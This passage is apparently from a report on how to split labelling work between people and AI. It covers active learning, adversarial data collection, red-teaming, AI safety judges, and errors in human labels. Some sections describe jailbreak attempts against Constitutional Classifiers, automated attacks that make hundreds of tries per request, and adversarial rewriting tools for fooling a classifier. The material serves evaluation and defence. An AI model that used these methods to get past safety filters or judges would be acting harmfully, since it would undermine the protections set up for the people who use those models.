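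When the researchers removed the half of the pool that scored lowest on confidence and variability, active learning needed only a third to a half as many labels as random selection. Removing 10% or 25% helped less. This is good evidence for the explanation, but the removal isn't practical, because it used the correct answers for the whole pool. Any method also had little to gain on VQA-2, where going from 200,000 labelled examples to 400,000 raised accuracy by only 2 points.

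These models are long out of date. Current ones can read text in photographs and interpret many symbols, so they could learn to answer many of these questions. But "What is on the shelf?" is ambiguous however capable the model is.

Human labels also correct fewer errors when items are ambiguous. Suppose an AI labeller gets 40% of its hard cases wrong, and a developer pays people $1,250 to relabel 500 of them. If people are wrong on 5% of these items, the number of errors falls from 200 to 25, at about $7 per error removed. If the items are so unclear that people are wrong on 30%, it falls only to 150, and each error removed costs $25. In Hakimi and colleagues' data, two people agreed on only 56% to 69% of comments about the most contested topics, compared with over 90% on clear-cut ones.

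The developer therefore needs items that the AI has probably mislabelled and that people can label correctly. *DALL* describes earlier work that ranks items by both the estimated chance of a wrong label and the difficulty of relabelling. RLTHF similarly concentrates on pairs where the reward model contradicts the AI label. It avoids most pairs in the middle of the ranking, where the reward model's scores barely favour either response and the AI label is right only slightly more than half the time.

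### Newer comparisons with random selection

Recent experiments with preference pairs have given mixed results. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted and random selection in online DPO, where a chatbot generates new answers throughout training and a judge labels pairs of them. The targeted method chose the prompts on which the chatbot was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted difference in quality. The experiments used four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, including GPT-5.

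Targeted selection did not consistently raise the trained chatbot's win rate against its starting version. With GPT-5 mini as the judge, random selection produced a higher win rate. The researchers suggest that modern models already have most of the knowledge they need, so a broad random sample of their own answers is enough to adjust their behaviour.

Targeting did help keep one weak model stable. When Gemma 2B trained on randomly selected pairs labelled by a safety model, its accuracy on general tests fell by an average of 9.6 points, because some runs collapsed. With targeted selection, its accuracy stayed about the same. The stronger models showed much smaller differences.

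Each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long with targeting. That is a serious drawback when AI labels cost a fraction of a cent, but it matters less when people supply the labels, because good human preference labels usually cost far more than the computing needed to choose them (*ActiveDPO*, 2025). The stronger reason for caution is that the chatbots didn't improve. But Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, and AI judges supplied all the labels, so human labels might give a different result.

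Other methods have done better in their developers' own tests. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) report matching or beating fixed selection methods with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. Two of their methods favour pairs of answers with a large predicted gap in quality, whereas margin sampling would pick near-ties. A model may be least certain about near-ties, but the two answers are so close in quality that a label may teach it little.

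Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also question whether older rules suit preference data. Many researchers have borrowed criteria from classical experimental design for choosing the measurements that most reduce uncertainty in a statistical model. Zhao and Jun argue that these criteria ignore the structure of preference learning. Their algorithms needed fewer labels than existing methods on real and simulated data.

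The best method can also change with the model. In the *ActiveDPO* experiments, one earlier method worked well with a Gemma model but did worse than random selection with Llama 2. Hakimi and colleagues tried four active learning methods on their TikTok comments, with both human and AI labels, and found no reliable advantage over random selection. They had already narrowed the pool to comments about immigration, which may have left less room for a selection method to help.

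Most of these experiments measured how well a model performed after training. A developer who wants to correct labels in a dataset can test targeting more directly. For $500, people can label 100 items that the uncertainty score flags and 100 drawn at random. If they find 30 wrong AI labels among the flagged items and 5 among the random ones, each error found costs about $8 with targeting and $50 without. If the two counts are similar, the uncertainty score isn't worth using. The random 100 can also begin an audit sample.

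## Experiments on adversarial examples written or labelled by people

Developers can only send people hard cases from the items they already have. People can also write new items to make a model fail, which may expose mistakes that no uncertainty score would flag. Sometimes a program produces the attacks, and people only judge whether they succeeded. Writing attacks takes more imagination and time than judging them, and experiments on the two test different things.

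### How the collection loop works

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowd workers try to fool a natural language inference (NLI) model, which decides whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither.

Each worker received a passage and a target label, then wrote a statement to fit the label. If the model labelled the statement correctly, the worker tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in later ones. If the model got it wrong, two other people checked the label, and a third broke any tie. The researchers then retrained the model on the new examples and began another round against the stronger version.

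One passage described a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. A worker wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The statement is definitely correct, but the model answered "neither".

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model under attack | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa |
| Statements that seemed to fool it | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Statements confirmed to have fooled it | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
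| Average time per confirmed failure | 3.3 min | 5.9 min | 4.7 min |
| RoBERTa's accuracy, trained on ordinary data | 54.0% | 24.2% | 22.4% |
| RoBERTa's accuracy, trained on all three rounds as well | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |

In rounds 2 and 3, about half of the apparent failures were not confirmed when checked. The check was worth paying for, because confirmed examples were much better training data than the same number of unconfirmed ones. If writers were paid $50 an hour, each failure would cost an average of about $4 in writing time, plus the cost of checking it.

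Training on the new examples raised accuracy by about 20 to 25 percentage points on the adversarial tests and changed it by less than half a point on two ordinary tests. The models are long out of date, but the experiment established the method that later studies used.

### Adversarial and ordinary questions compared

Nie and colleagues' adversarial and ordinary examples came from different writers working under different instructions. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, removed this difference by assigning writers at random. Everyone wrote five questions about the opening of a Wikipedia article and highlighted the answers. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a model called ELECTRA, and the third worked without a model. Writers earned $0.75 for each set of five questions, plus $0.15 for every question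 that fooled the model. The study took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced more than 150,000 questions.

The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of questions from different groups. The table gives the percentage of RoBERTa's answers that exactly matched the reference answer after training on about 11,300 questions.

| Test set | Trained on questions that fooled BERT | Trained on random questions by the same writers | Trained on ordinary questions |
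|---|---|---|---|
| New questions that fooled BERT | 49.2 | 48.0 | 42.9 |
| Earlier questions written to fool BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| DROP (also adversarial) | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD (Wikipedia) | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA (news) | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
| BioASQ (biomedicine) | 35.6 | 40.4 | 41.3 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests but usually worsened them elsewhere. BERT did significantly better on 9 of 12 outside datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on adversarial ones.

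The bonus probably explains part of this. Writers who noticed that BERT was good at dates had a reason to stop asking about them. Of the 1,130 held-out questions from each source, 148 ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 that had fooled BERT. Training only on successful attacks therefore gives a model too few common questions. Randomly chosen questions by the same writers, including failed attempts to fool the model, usually made better training data, so developers who have paid for failed attempts should keep them.

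Adding the adversarial questions to the researchers' existing 23,100 ordinary ones reduced the harm but still brought no clear benefit on the outside datasets.

### What changes after 20 rounds

One round of attacks may reveal only a few of a model's weaknesses. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of an NLI task, using only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly. They collected 550 statements per round from each of three groups. One group worked without a model, one attacked a fixed model, and one attacked a model retrained after every round. Experts wrote about 1,000 test statements without trying to fool any model.

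Ordinary statements gave the best accuracy after four rounds, when each group had written 2,200 statements. But their benefit soon levelled off, and after 20 rounds the statements written against the retrained model gave better accuracy. The model trained on these adversarial statements was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements, which implies that the latter was about 79% accurate. People scored 93.2%. Each adversarial statement cost about twice as much as an ordinary one, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value in the long run. With ALBERT, a stronger model, the reduction in errors was smaller, about 16%.

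Even after 20 rounds, the advantage was limited to those ten paragraphs. On two outside test sets, models trained on any of the three groups' data were about as accurate as the model was before the experiment. The final training sets also contained about 700 checked statements per paragraph, far more than a developer could afford for every topic in a large dataset. These results favour spending a small training budget on ordinary examples.

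### The injury classifier

Some failures are so harmful that a developer may care more about preventing them than about average accuracy. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied this problem in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, using a harmless stand-in for such failures. They trained a classifier to filter the output of a story-writing model by rejecting any new sentence that introduced an injury to a character.

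They started with 166,210 labelled story excerpts, then added three sets of adversarial examples. Contractors wrote 1,492 excerpts that they believed contained an injury and that the classifier rated safe. GPT-3, an early language model, paraphrased such excerpts to produce 12,514 more. Contractors produced another 4,904 with a rewriting tool that highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. As in Nie and colleagues' study, many apparent failures were doubtful. Labellers found an injury in only 46% of the excerpts written without the tool and 62% of those written with it.

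For each adversarial example they added, the researchers removed an ordinary one, so the training set stayed the same size.

| | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find a failure without the tool | 20 min | 44 min |
| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 min | 26 min |
| Injuries missed in ordinary excerpts | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time needed to find a failure. At $50 an hour, finding a failure with the tool would cost about $22 after the training, up from $11. The final classifier also caught more of the examples written against earlier versions. Most examples that fooled it also fooled those earlier versions, so the training probably hadn't created many new weaknesses.

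The remaining failures seemed milder, too. In one excerpt that fooled the original classifier, a character reveals that another has lost a hand. In a small sample of excerpts that fooled the final classifier, the worst only implied that a character's father had died earlier. But this comparison is based on one researcher's ratings of ten excerpts per classifier. The researchers also found more serious failures than the contractors did with the same tool, so the times in the table depend on who is attacking.

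Ziegler and colleagues couldn't tell whether adversarial training had helped on ordinary text. They tested on 100,033 excerpts, each labelled by at least two people, and only 2,447 contained an injury. Both classifiers missed two of those, so the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.26%. They attribute much of the low miss rate to a very cautious threshold, which also rejected about a quarter of the harmless excerpts. The test needed at least 200,000 labels, which would cost at least $16,000 even at the 8 cents per label that Hakimi and colleagues paid.

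### Why adversarial examples can't measure an error rate

Anyone can check an adversarial example and see that the model fails on it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes this use of adversarial testing as a kind of "existence proof". But a developer can't use such examples as an audit sample, because nobody can calculate the chance that a writer would think of a particular sentence.

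Nie and colleagues' first test set contains only statements that BERT got wrong, so BERT scored 0% on it, although it got 91% right on an ordinary test. If BERT had been right 99% of the time, workers would have needed longer to fill the test set, but the score would still have been 0%.

An adversarial test set can rank a weaker model above a stronger one. Nie and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa on ordinary data and the first two rounds of adversarial examples. RoBERTa was more accurate than BERT on an ordinary test (91% to 86%) but less accurate on the third round of adversarial examples (20% to 33%). Workers had written that round to fool RoBERTa, so the examples targeted its weaknesses rather than BERT's.

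The time needed to find a failure doesn't give an error rate either, because people may overlook common failures and quickly find rare ones. It can show whether a model has become harder for a particular group of people to fool, and Ziegler and colleagues used it sensibly for that purpose.

Writing adversarial examples is still a good way to discover rare failures. If an AI labeller gets one message in 1,000 wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no errors. A person who suspects a weakness could write a message that tests it in a few minutes. If the AI labeller mislabels that message, the developer can search the dataset for similar ones and audit them as a separate group, as described earlier.

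### Human and automated attackers

Programs now do much of red-teaming, the search for harmful behaviour in AI systems. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analysed attempts at a set of security challenges. People working by hand succeeded 47.6% of the time, compared with 63.1% for those who combined manual attempts with automation and 76.9% for those who relied entirely on automation. But only 3% to 5% of users automated anything, and they may have been more skilled to begin with, so the gap doesn't show how much automation itself helped.

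Comparing people and programs by successes per attempt would be no fairer. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that programs often make orders of magnitude more attempts than people, and that open competitions attract many inexperienced attackers who lower the human average. A better test would give people and programs the same budget and count the distinct failures that independent reviewers confirmed.

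Automation can also spare people from reading distressing material, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes, and it can quickly turn a discovery into training data. Google reports in *Gemini 2.5* (2025) that automated red-teaming greatly shortened the time between finding a problem and fixing it. The company uses it alongside human red-teaming.

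People are most useful for finding kinds of harm that the developer hasn't listed. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that benchmark comparisons favour automation because they fix the harms in advance, so no attacker gets credit for finding a new kind. Gaikwad found that a current open-weight model gave harmful answers to non-English prompts, which English benchmarks would miss. A program could search other languages too, but only after someone realises that they matter. Gaikwad recommends evaluators who work in different settings from the developers. For testing an AI labeller, these could be moderators who know the local slang.

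Skilled human red-teaming can take thousands of hours. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of filters that protected Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants in a bug-bounty programme looked for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get past the filters on all ten test questions. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417), which would cost about $236,000 at $50 an hour. The estimate of hours relies partly on self-reports and may be too high. The paper reports that the filters withstood the attacks. This is good evidence that a universal jailbreak was hard for these people to find, but it doesn't show what share of dangerous messages the filters would miss.

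In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which tested a later version, people wrote the attacks and a language model graded them. The grader compared each answer with the details that an unprotected model had given. Using a model to grade saves human work, but the result depends on the grader's accuracy.

### Human labels for machine-made attacks

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested several AI graders against human labels. The researchers used five automated methods to try to make four open-weight models answer 100 harmful requests. People then labelled 6,642 of the answers that an AI judge had flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 of these and hired contractors to label the rest. They checked 90 of the contractors' labels and agreed with 95% of them.

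People judged only 1,437 of the flagged answers harmful, or 22%. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers, but its counts and score distribution support 22%.) The researchers tested four other judges on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, these judges did only slightly better than chance. They also tended to fail on the same answers. One was right 54% of the time overall, but only 17% of the time when all the others were wrong.

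The researchers excluded every answer that the first judge had passed, including most of the plain refusals that any judge would find easy, so these results don't mean that AI judges are right only half the time on all attacks. They did this to save money, since one method made up to 10,000 attempts per request and nearly all of them failed. But it also means the study can't measure how many harmful answers the first judge missed, just as labelling only hard cases can't reveal confident errors.

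*SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in models that process audio, had people label 500 answers, including some that an AI judge had passed and some that it had flagged. The labellers did not know the judge's verdicts or which model had produced each answer.

| | AI judge: safe | AI judge: unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| People: safe | 271 | 43 |
| People: unsafe | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with people on 90.8% of the answers. Of the answers it flagged, 81% were unsafe, compared with 22% in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. The two studies used different judges, models and attacks, and a judge's accuracy in one test may not carry over to another. A developer can check a judge inexpensively by restyling answers that people have already labelled, as in the bias tests described earlier. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) tested four safety judges on restyled answers and on answers altered to mislead them.

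A judge's mistakes can also make one model look safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected attack success rate as

reported rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of successful attacks that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of failed attacks that it flags by mistake. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each of two models, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. If it flags 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures for one model, the reported rate is 60%. If it flags 76% and 16% for the other, the rate is 46%. The models are equally vulnerable, but one appears much safer.

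Repeated attempts make comparisons even harder. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published result in which one attack method succeeded on 89% of requests with 392 tries per request, while another succeeded on 31% with one try per request. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries. A 1% false alarm rate on harmless answers has the same effect, so a model that never gave a harmful answer could seem to fail on nearly every request.

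The correction with human anchors described earlier therefore has to be made separately for each combination of model and attack method. With four models and five methods, 100 labels for each combination would cost $5,000 at $2.50 per label. Some of those labels should go to a random sample of the answers that the judge passed.

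## How working labelling pipelines divide the work

An organisation that labels data at scale has to decide which items people label, how many they label and what the AI does with those labels. Several teams have published accounts of their pipelines, but they mostly report on their own work and rarely run a version without people, so it is often hard to tell how much the human labels contributed.

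### Human preferences that guide millions of AI labels

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how Skywork AI built a training set for reward models. The company gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. People worked only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds.

A language model described each pair of answers before people labelled it. The description gave the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice was, and instructions for judging the answers. People corrected the description and picked the better answer. They could consult search engines and language models but had to decide for themselves. For objective pairs, a model had often already marked each answer as correct or incorrect, so people may have repeated some of its mistakes.

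In each round, the researchers used the human labels first to test a reward model trained on AI labels. When the model chose the wrong answer in a human-labelled pair, they retrieved up to eight similar pairs from a pool of unchecked ones. When it chose the right answer, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. That is three pairs at p = 0.7 and one at p = 0.9. Several language models then labelled the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

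Like RLTHF, this method looks for a reward model's weak spots, but AI supplies most of the new labels there. Human labellers focused on objective pairs with little controversy. Many pairs had no clear winner, such as two answers that both asked the user to clarify a vague question. Labellers discarded a pair if they couldn't decide.

In the second stage, models checked the remaining pairs without human help. One filter kept a pair only if its existing label agreed with a reward model trained solely on human labels, and with either the AI labellers or the main reward model. When people judged random samples, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filtering had kept and 92% of those it had reversed. About one in seven of the kept labels was wrong or debatable. The paper doesn't give the sample sizes, so these figures can't establish a minimum label quality.

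Fewer than 20 people did the labelling over about nine months. They would have produced roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels at the reported pace of 2,000 to 3,000 a week. That many labels would have cost between $8,000 and $84,000 at the reported $0.10 to $0.70 each. The paper says only that people fully checked "fewer than 500K pairs", so the true number is uncertain. Some of the researchers also labelled pairs without pay.

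### What the human labels added

Liu and colleagues ran a version without people. The table gives the reward models' average accuracy, in percent, on several benchmarks after eight rounds.

| Training data | With human guidance | Without human guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that passed the checks | 79.0 | 74.2 |
| The same, plus rejected pairs with labels reversed | 83.0 | 74.5 |

Training on the unchecked pairs gave 72.2%, so AI checking alone added about 2 points and human guidance added another 5 to 9. The AI-only version used pairs that the full pipeline had collected, so it may have kept some benefit from human guidance.

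This is the best evidence from a working pipeline that a small share of human labels can improve a very large dataset. However, the researchers couldn't afford to use the newest reasoning models for all the AI labelling. The combined verdicts of every language model used in the project scored 86.0% on seven benchmarks, about the same as their best reward model trained on the 26 million pairs. Human guidance might have added less if judges that strong had been used from the first round.

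The gain also depended on how people worked. In a separate test of one round, the starting reward model scored 71.0%.

| What people had when labelling | Score after one round |
|---|---|
| The conversation and two answers | 71.4 |
| The AI's description as well | 72.1 |
| The description, full instructions and outside tools | 74.2 |

Each condition used a different batch of pairs, and the choice of batch alone could change the score by up to 0.6 points, so the gain from plain human preferences may be noise. A developer who tried only plain preferences might have concluded that human labels were useless.

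Liu and colleagues suggest how to divide a $50,000 budget, but their plan would cost more than that. They propose 50,000 human labels at $0.50 each, 500,000 AI labels at $0.05 each and automated checks on several million more pairs at $0.01 each. The human and AI labels alone would use the whole budget, and checking three million pairs would add $30,000.

### Tuning a safety grader with 518 labels

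A smaller set of human labels can be enough when people write the rules and an AI applies them. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method OpenAI developed for teaching a chatbot when and how to refuse requests. One rule was that a refusal should contain a short apology and no judgemental language.

The researchers broke the rules into yes/no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology". For each answer, an AI grader estimates the probability φ that each statement is true. The chatbot's total reward is

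R = R_helpful + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ,

where R_helpful comes from a reward model trained on human preferences about helpfulness. To set the weights w, the researchers had a model write four answers to each prompt, such as a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and a harmful answer. The rules determined the ranking, so nobody had to label these answers. For each pair, the fitting procedure minimised

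max(0, 1 + R(worse answer) − R(better answer)),

which is zero only when the better answer scores at least 1 point higher.

Researchers used the human labels to tune the grader. They generated 518 answers that covered the various rules and topics, marked which statements were true of each, and reworded the grader's prompts to improve its accuracy. The largest grader reached 93.6% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for the next largest and 43.8% for the smallest. Accuracy may be lower in ordinary use, because the researchers tuned the prompts on these answers, which weren't a random sample of real conversations.

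To evaluate the chatbots, researchers judged answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had written them.

| Safety training | Answers without harmful content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rules and AI grader | 97.3% | 97.0% |

The rules gave a better balance between safety and needless refusals, but the human-trained model was safer. It also produced fewer harmful answers on a public set of unsafe prompts, according to three automated checks. A developer who considers one harmful answer much worse than several needless refusals might still prefer the human-trained model.

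The human-trained model's refusals came partly from a mistake in collecting the data. Its first version refused every safe request in the test. People had compared four answers to each prompt, but only a third of the sets for safe requests included a refusal they could rate poorly. The researchers added refusals to the other sets and retrained the model, which reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

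When Mu and colleagues cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the resulting model did slightly worse on both measures than the models trained with the rules or with all the human labels. This is only a rough comparison, because different people labelled the two sets of 518. It suggests that a few hundred labels may be more useful for tuning a grader than for training a chatbot directly. But the ablations didn't include a grader with untuned prompts, so they don't show how much the 518 labels added to the written rules. The rule-based method also relied on a large set of human helpfulness preferences. Safety comparisons made up only about 1% of the human-trained reward model's data.

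### Sending product images to a model or a person

Some pipelines use people to make final decisions on individual items. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one at the online retailer Wayfair, which decides whether a photograph can be a product's main image. The photograph has to satisfy 11 rules. For example, it can't show a person or added text, and at least 75% of the product's front has to be visible.

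People labelled 9,358 examples as part of a review that Wayfair required before launch. The router learned from 6,550 of them to estimate three probabilities for each new image: that a fast model will be right, that the same model will be right if it reasons first, and that both will be wrong. It sends the image to a person if the third probability is high or the first two are both low. Otherwise, it uses reasoning only when

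P(reasoning right) − P(fast right) > λ × extra cost,

where training adjusts λ to keep spending within a set budget.

The table gives the results for 1,405 test images. The last column follows from the reported figures.

| Method | Sent to people | Reported accuracy | Accuracy of remaining AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model only | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| Reasoning only | 0% | 69.3% | 69.3% |
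| Confidence rule | 20.0% | 82.0% | 77.5% |
| Router | 21.7% | 82.8% | 78.0% |

The reported accuracy counts every image sent to a person as correct. About 22% of the AI labels that nobody reviewed (around 240) were wrong. People may also mislabel the images they review, many of which are ambiguous. For example, on 17% of images, both models misjudged whether the product was the main focus, but they never both failed on any of the six objective rules. If people were right on 90% of the images they reviewed, the router's overall accuracy would be 80.6%.

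Choosing which images to send to people still helped considerably. The fast model was wrong on 60% of those images, compared with 32% of all images. Sending a random 21.7% to people would have given an overall accuracy of about 76%, instead of 82.8%.

The router had little advantage over the confidence rule, which sends an image to a person when both models' reported confidence is too low. Their accuracies were nearly the same, although the router needed thousands of training labels. Its main advantage was a larger cut in reasoning costs, 66% compared with 55% for the rule, but it sent 17 more images per 1,000 to people. At $2.50 each, those would cost about $42. Reasoning about all 1,000 images would cost only about $1 at Claude Haiku 5.5's price, assuming 2,000 tokens each.

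Lyu and colleagues propose using the reviewed images to retrain the router and clarify the rules. Wayfair would also need people to check a random sample of the unreviewed images after launch.

### Checking an AI grader against physicians

In medicine, people can write down what a good answer should contain and leave most of the grading to an AI. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, has 5,000 health conversations, and physicians wrote the scoring criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. The 262 physicians who worked on it also helped check the AI grading, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*.

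The criteria can be used many times. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), GPT-4.1 graded 3,474 of Google's AI-written answers to medical searches, which required 41,180 separate judgements. The paper also describes HealthBench's set of 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 answers. Those grades cover 34 criteria shared between conversations, but about 85% of the criteria used to grade Google's answers applied to a single conversation. GPT-4.1 could be more or less accurate on these than on the shared criteria.

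Later studies have used macro-F1 to compare AI graders with physicians, with "criterion met" and "criterion not met" as the two classes. On 52 HealthBench cases with 852 physician labels, *JHealthBench-L* (2026) reports scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for AI graders and 0.728 for physicians compared with one another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports 0.930 for an AI grader on 1,296 judgements, and an average of 0.904 for individual physicians.

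The difference may come partly from the reference labels. The second benchmark compared the AI grader with the majority vote of three physicians, which removes some individual mistakes. It compared each physician with the other two, and a fourth physician settled their disagreements. The AI's small lead therefore doesn't show that it was more accurate than a physician. The benchmarks also used different criteria.

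Written criteria probably account for part of these graders' success. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), the scores of a grader with criteria correlated with physicians' scores at 0.54, compared with 0.26 for an AI judge without them. AI generated the criteria, and two physicians largely approved those they reviewed. This suggests that physicians may not always need to write the criteria themselves, but two reviewers are too few to be sure.

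Other results are less favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison in which the best of five AI judges reproduced clinicians' ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and it recommends checking a judge on each criterion separately. *ClinConsensus* (2026) found that, for every model tested, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a judge adjusted to match physicians did. Such strictness lowers scores but doesn't necessarily change the models' ranking.

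A developer can also use physicians' labels to choose the grader. *JHealthBench-L* compared candidate graders on 997 physician-labelled items. It fixed the selection rule beforehand so that the researchers could not change it to favour a particular grader. When the chosen grader came from the same developer as a model under test, the researchers also reported that model's rank under a second grader.

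### The dispute over search results

Researchers disagree about how far AI can replace people in judging search results. A relevance judgement states whether a document answers a search query, and search systems are scored using these judgements. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has organised comparisons of search systems since 1991. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) says that six contractors usually take two to four weeks to judge one set of TREC tasks. At 40 hours a week and $50 an hour, that would cost $24,000 to $48,000.

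An analysis of a TREC task in 2024 concluded that judgements from an AI tool called UMBRELA could replace human ones for comparing whole systems. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) describes similar findings, including a Kendall's τ of 0.8 or higher between rankings from human and AI judgements. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so 0.8 means that they agree on 90% of pairs if there are no ties. At 0.8, two rankings of 50 systems would still disagree on about 120 of the 1,225 pairs, possibly including some that involve the best systems.

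The main objection is that agreement on existing systems may not last. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) points out that a team can use an AI judge as the last step of its own search system. The system will then score well for matching the judge, even where the judge is wrong. One team deliberately submitted such entries to TREC in 2024.

An AI judge can also penalise real progress, because a new system's score falls when it finds relevant documents that the judge fails to recognise. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* therefore argues that the judge sets an upper limit on measured performance. Dorner and colleagues proved a related result for judges that grade models better than themselves. Some critics add that only people can decide what is useful to people, an objection that would remain even if AI judges agreed more closely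 with human judges.

The evidence supports using AI judgements to compare ordinary systems whose scores are far apart. It is much weaker for systems that are nearly tied, better than the judge, or built to score well with it. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (2023) sets out a range of ways to divide the work between people and machines. *LLMs as Assessors* describes calibrating AI scores with a few human judgements, and its eventual aim is to use people only where the AI has low confidence. That would miss the AI's confident errors, so a correction like Divekar's is safer.

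### What leading developers disclose

Leading AI developers have published only parts of their labelling pipelines. In the accounts from OpenAI and Anthropic described so far, people wrote the rules, principles or medical criteria and AI applied them at scale, although both companies also used human preferences. Some of these accounts are years old, and current practice may differ.

Online platforms face similar choices when they label abusive messages. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which AI labels or generates many examples and people check quality and subtle cases. It describes evidence that Flan-T5 and OPT-IML tended to miss abuse, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2's chat version flagged too much. These models are all outdated, but a developer who switches AI labellers may still reverse the bias without noticing. In another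 study covered by the review, models that explained why messages were toxic often left out the offensive words, which a classifier needed to learn.

Budgets are harder to find, and among the pipelines in this section, only Skywork's account gives a price per human label. The advertised pay for experts shows that developers still buy expensive human work, but not how much of it goes into labelling, creating new problems or checking AI. Published accounts probably also overrepresent successful pipelines, since a company has little reason to describe one that failed.

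## How reliable the human labels are

An audit counts an AI label as wrong when it differs from the reference label, so a quality floor is no more reliable than the reference labels behind it. Those labels can fail in four ways. A reviewer who sees the message "Lovely house. Shame if it caught fire." may know that it is a threat but click "harmless" by mistake. Two careful reviewers may disagree about it because their instructions don't mention veiled threats. Another may see that the AI has marked the message harmless and go along with it. And if a threat is written in slang that the reviewer doesn't know, even a careful reviewer may miss it. A second reviewer will probably catch the wrong click, but the other problems can persist however many reviewers check the label.

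### How human mistakes distort an audit

Suppose an AI labeller and human labellers each get 5% of yes/no labels wrong, and their mistakes are independent. An audit of 1,000 items would give roughly these counts.

| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 902 | 48 |
| AI wrong | 48 | 2 |

The two labels differ on about 95 items, so the developer estimates an error rate of 9.5%, nearly twice the true rate. Even a perfect AI labeller would appear to be wrong 5% of the time. A developer with a 5% limit might then pay people to relabel items even though the AI labels already met the limit and the human labels are no more accurate.

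If the developer knows how often people are wrong, a correction is possible. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* gives a formula for correcting an AI judge's verdicts, and it works for human reviewers too. If m is the share of mismatches and people are wrong at a rate h on both kinds of item, the AI's error rate is

e = (m − h) / (1 − 2h) = (0.095 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 5%.

The answer is very sensitive to h. With the same mismatches, the AI's error rate would be 6.9% if people were wrong 3% of the time, and 2.9% if they were wrong 7% of the time. The formula also holds only if people and the AI make mistakes independently. If both were wrong on the same 5% of items, the audit would find no mismatches.

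It is often simpler to have an expert recheck the mismatches without knowing which label came from the AI. In the example, the expert would find the AI at fault in about half of the 95 cases, for an estimated AI error rate of about 4.8%. At the $20 estimated earlier for an attorney's label, the recheck costs $1,900, compared with $20,000 for all 1,000 items. It misses items where the AI and the reviewer made the same mistake, so the expert should also see a random sample of the matches.

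### How often people disagree

Estimates of the error rate in preference data depend on what counts as an error. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flagged 3.6% of the 28,264 samples in HelpSteer, a public human-labelled dataset, as probable noise. In HelpSteer2, three to five people labelled each of about 12,000 pairs. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found that these labellers disagreed about which answer was better on 24% of the pairs, not counting those where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference.

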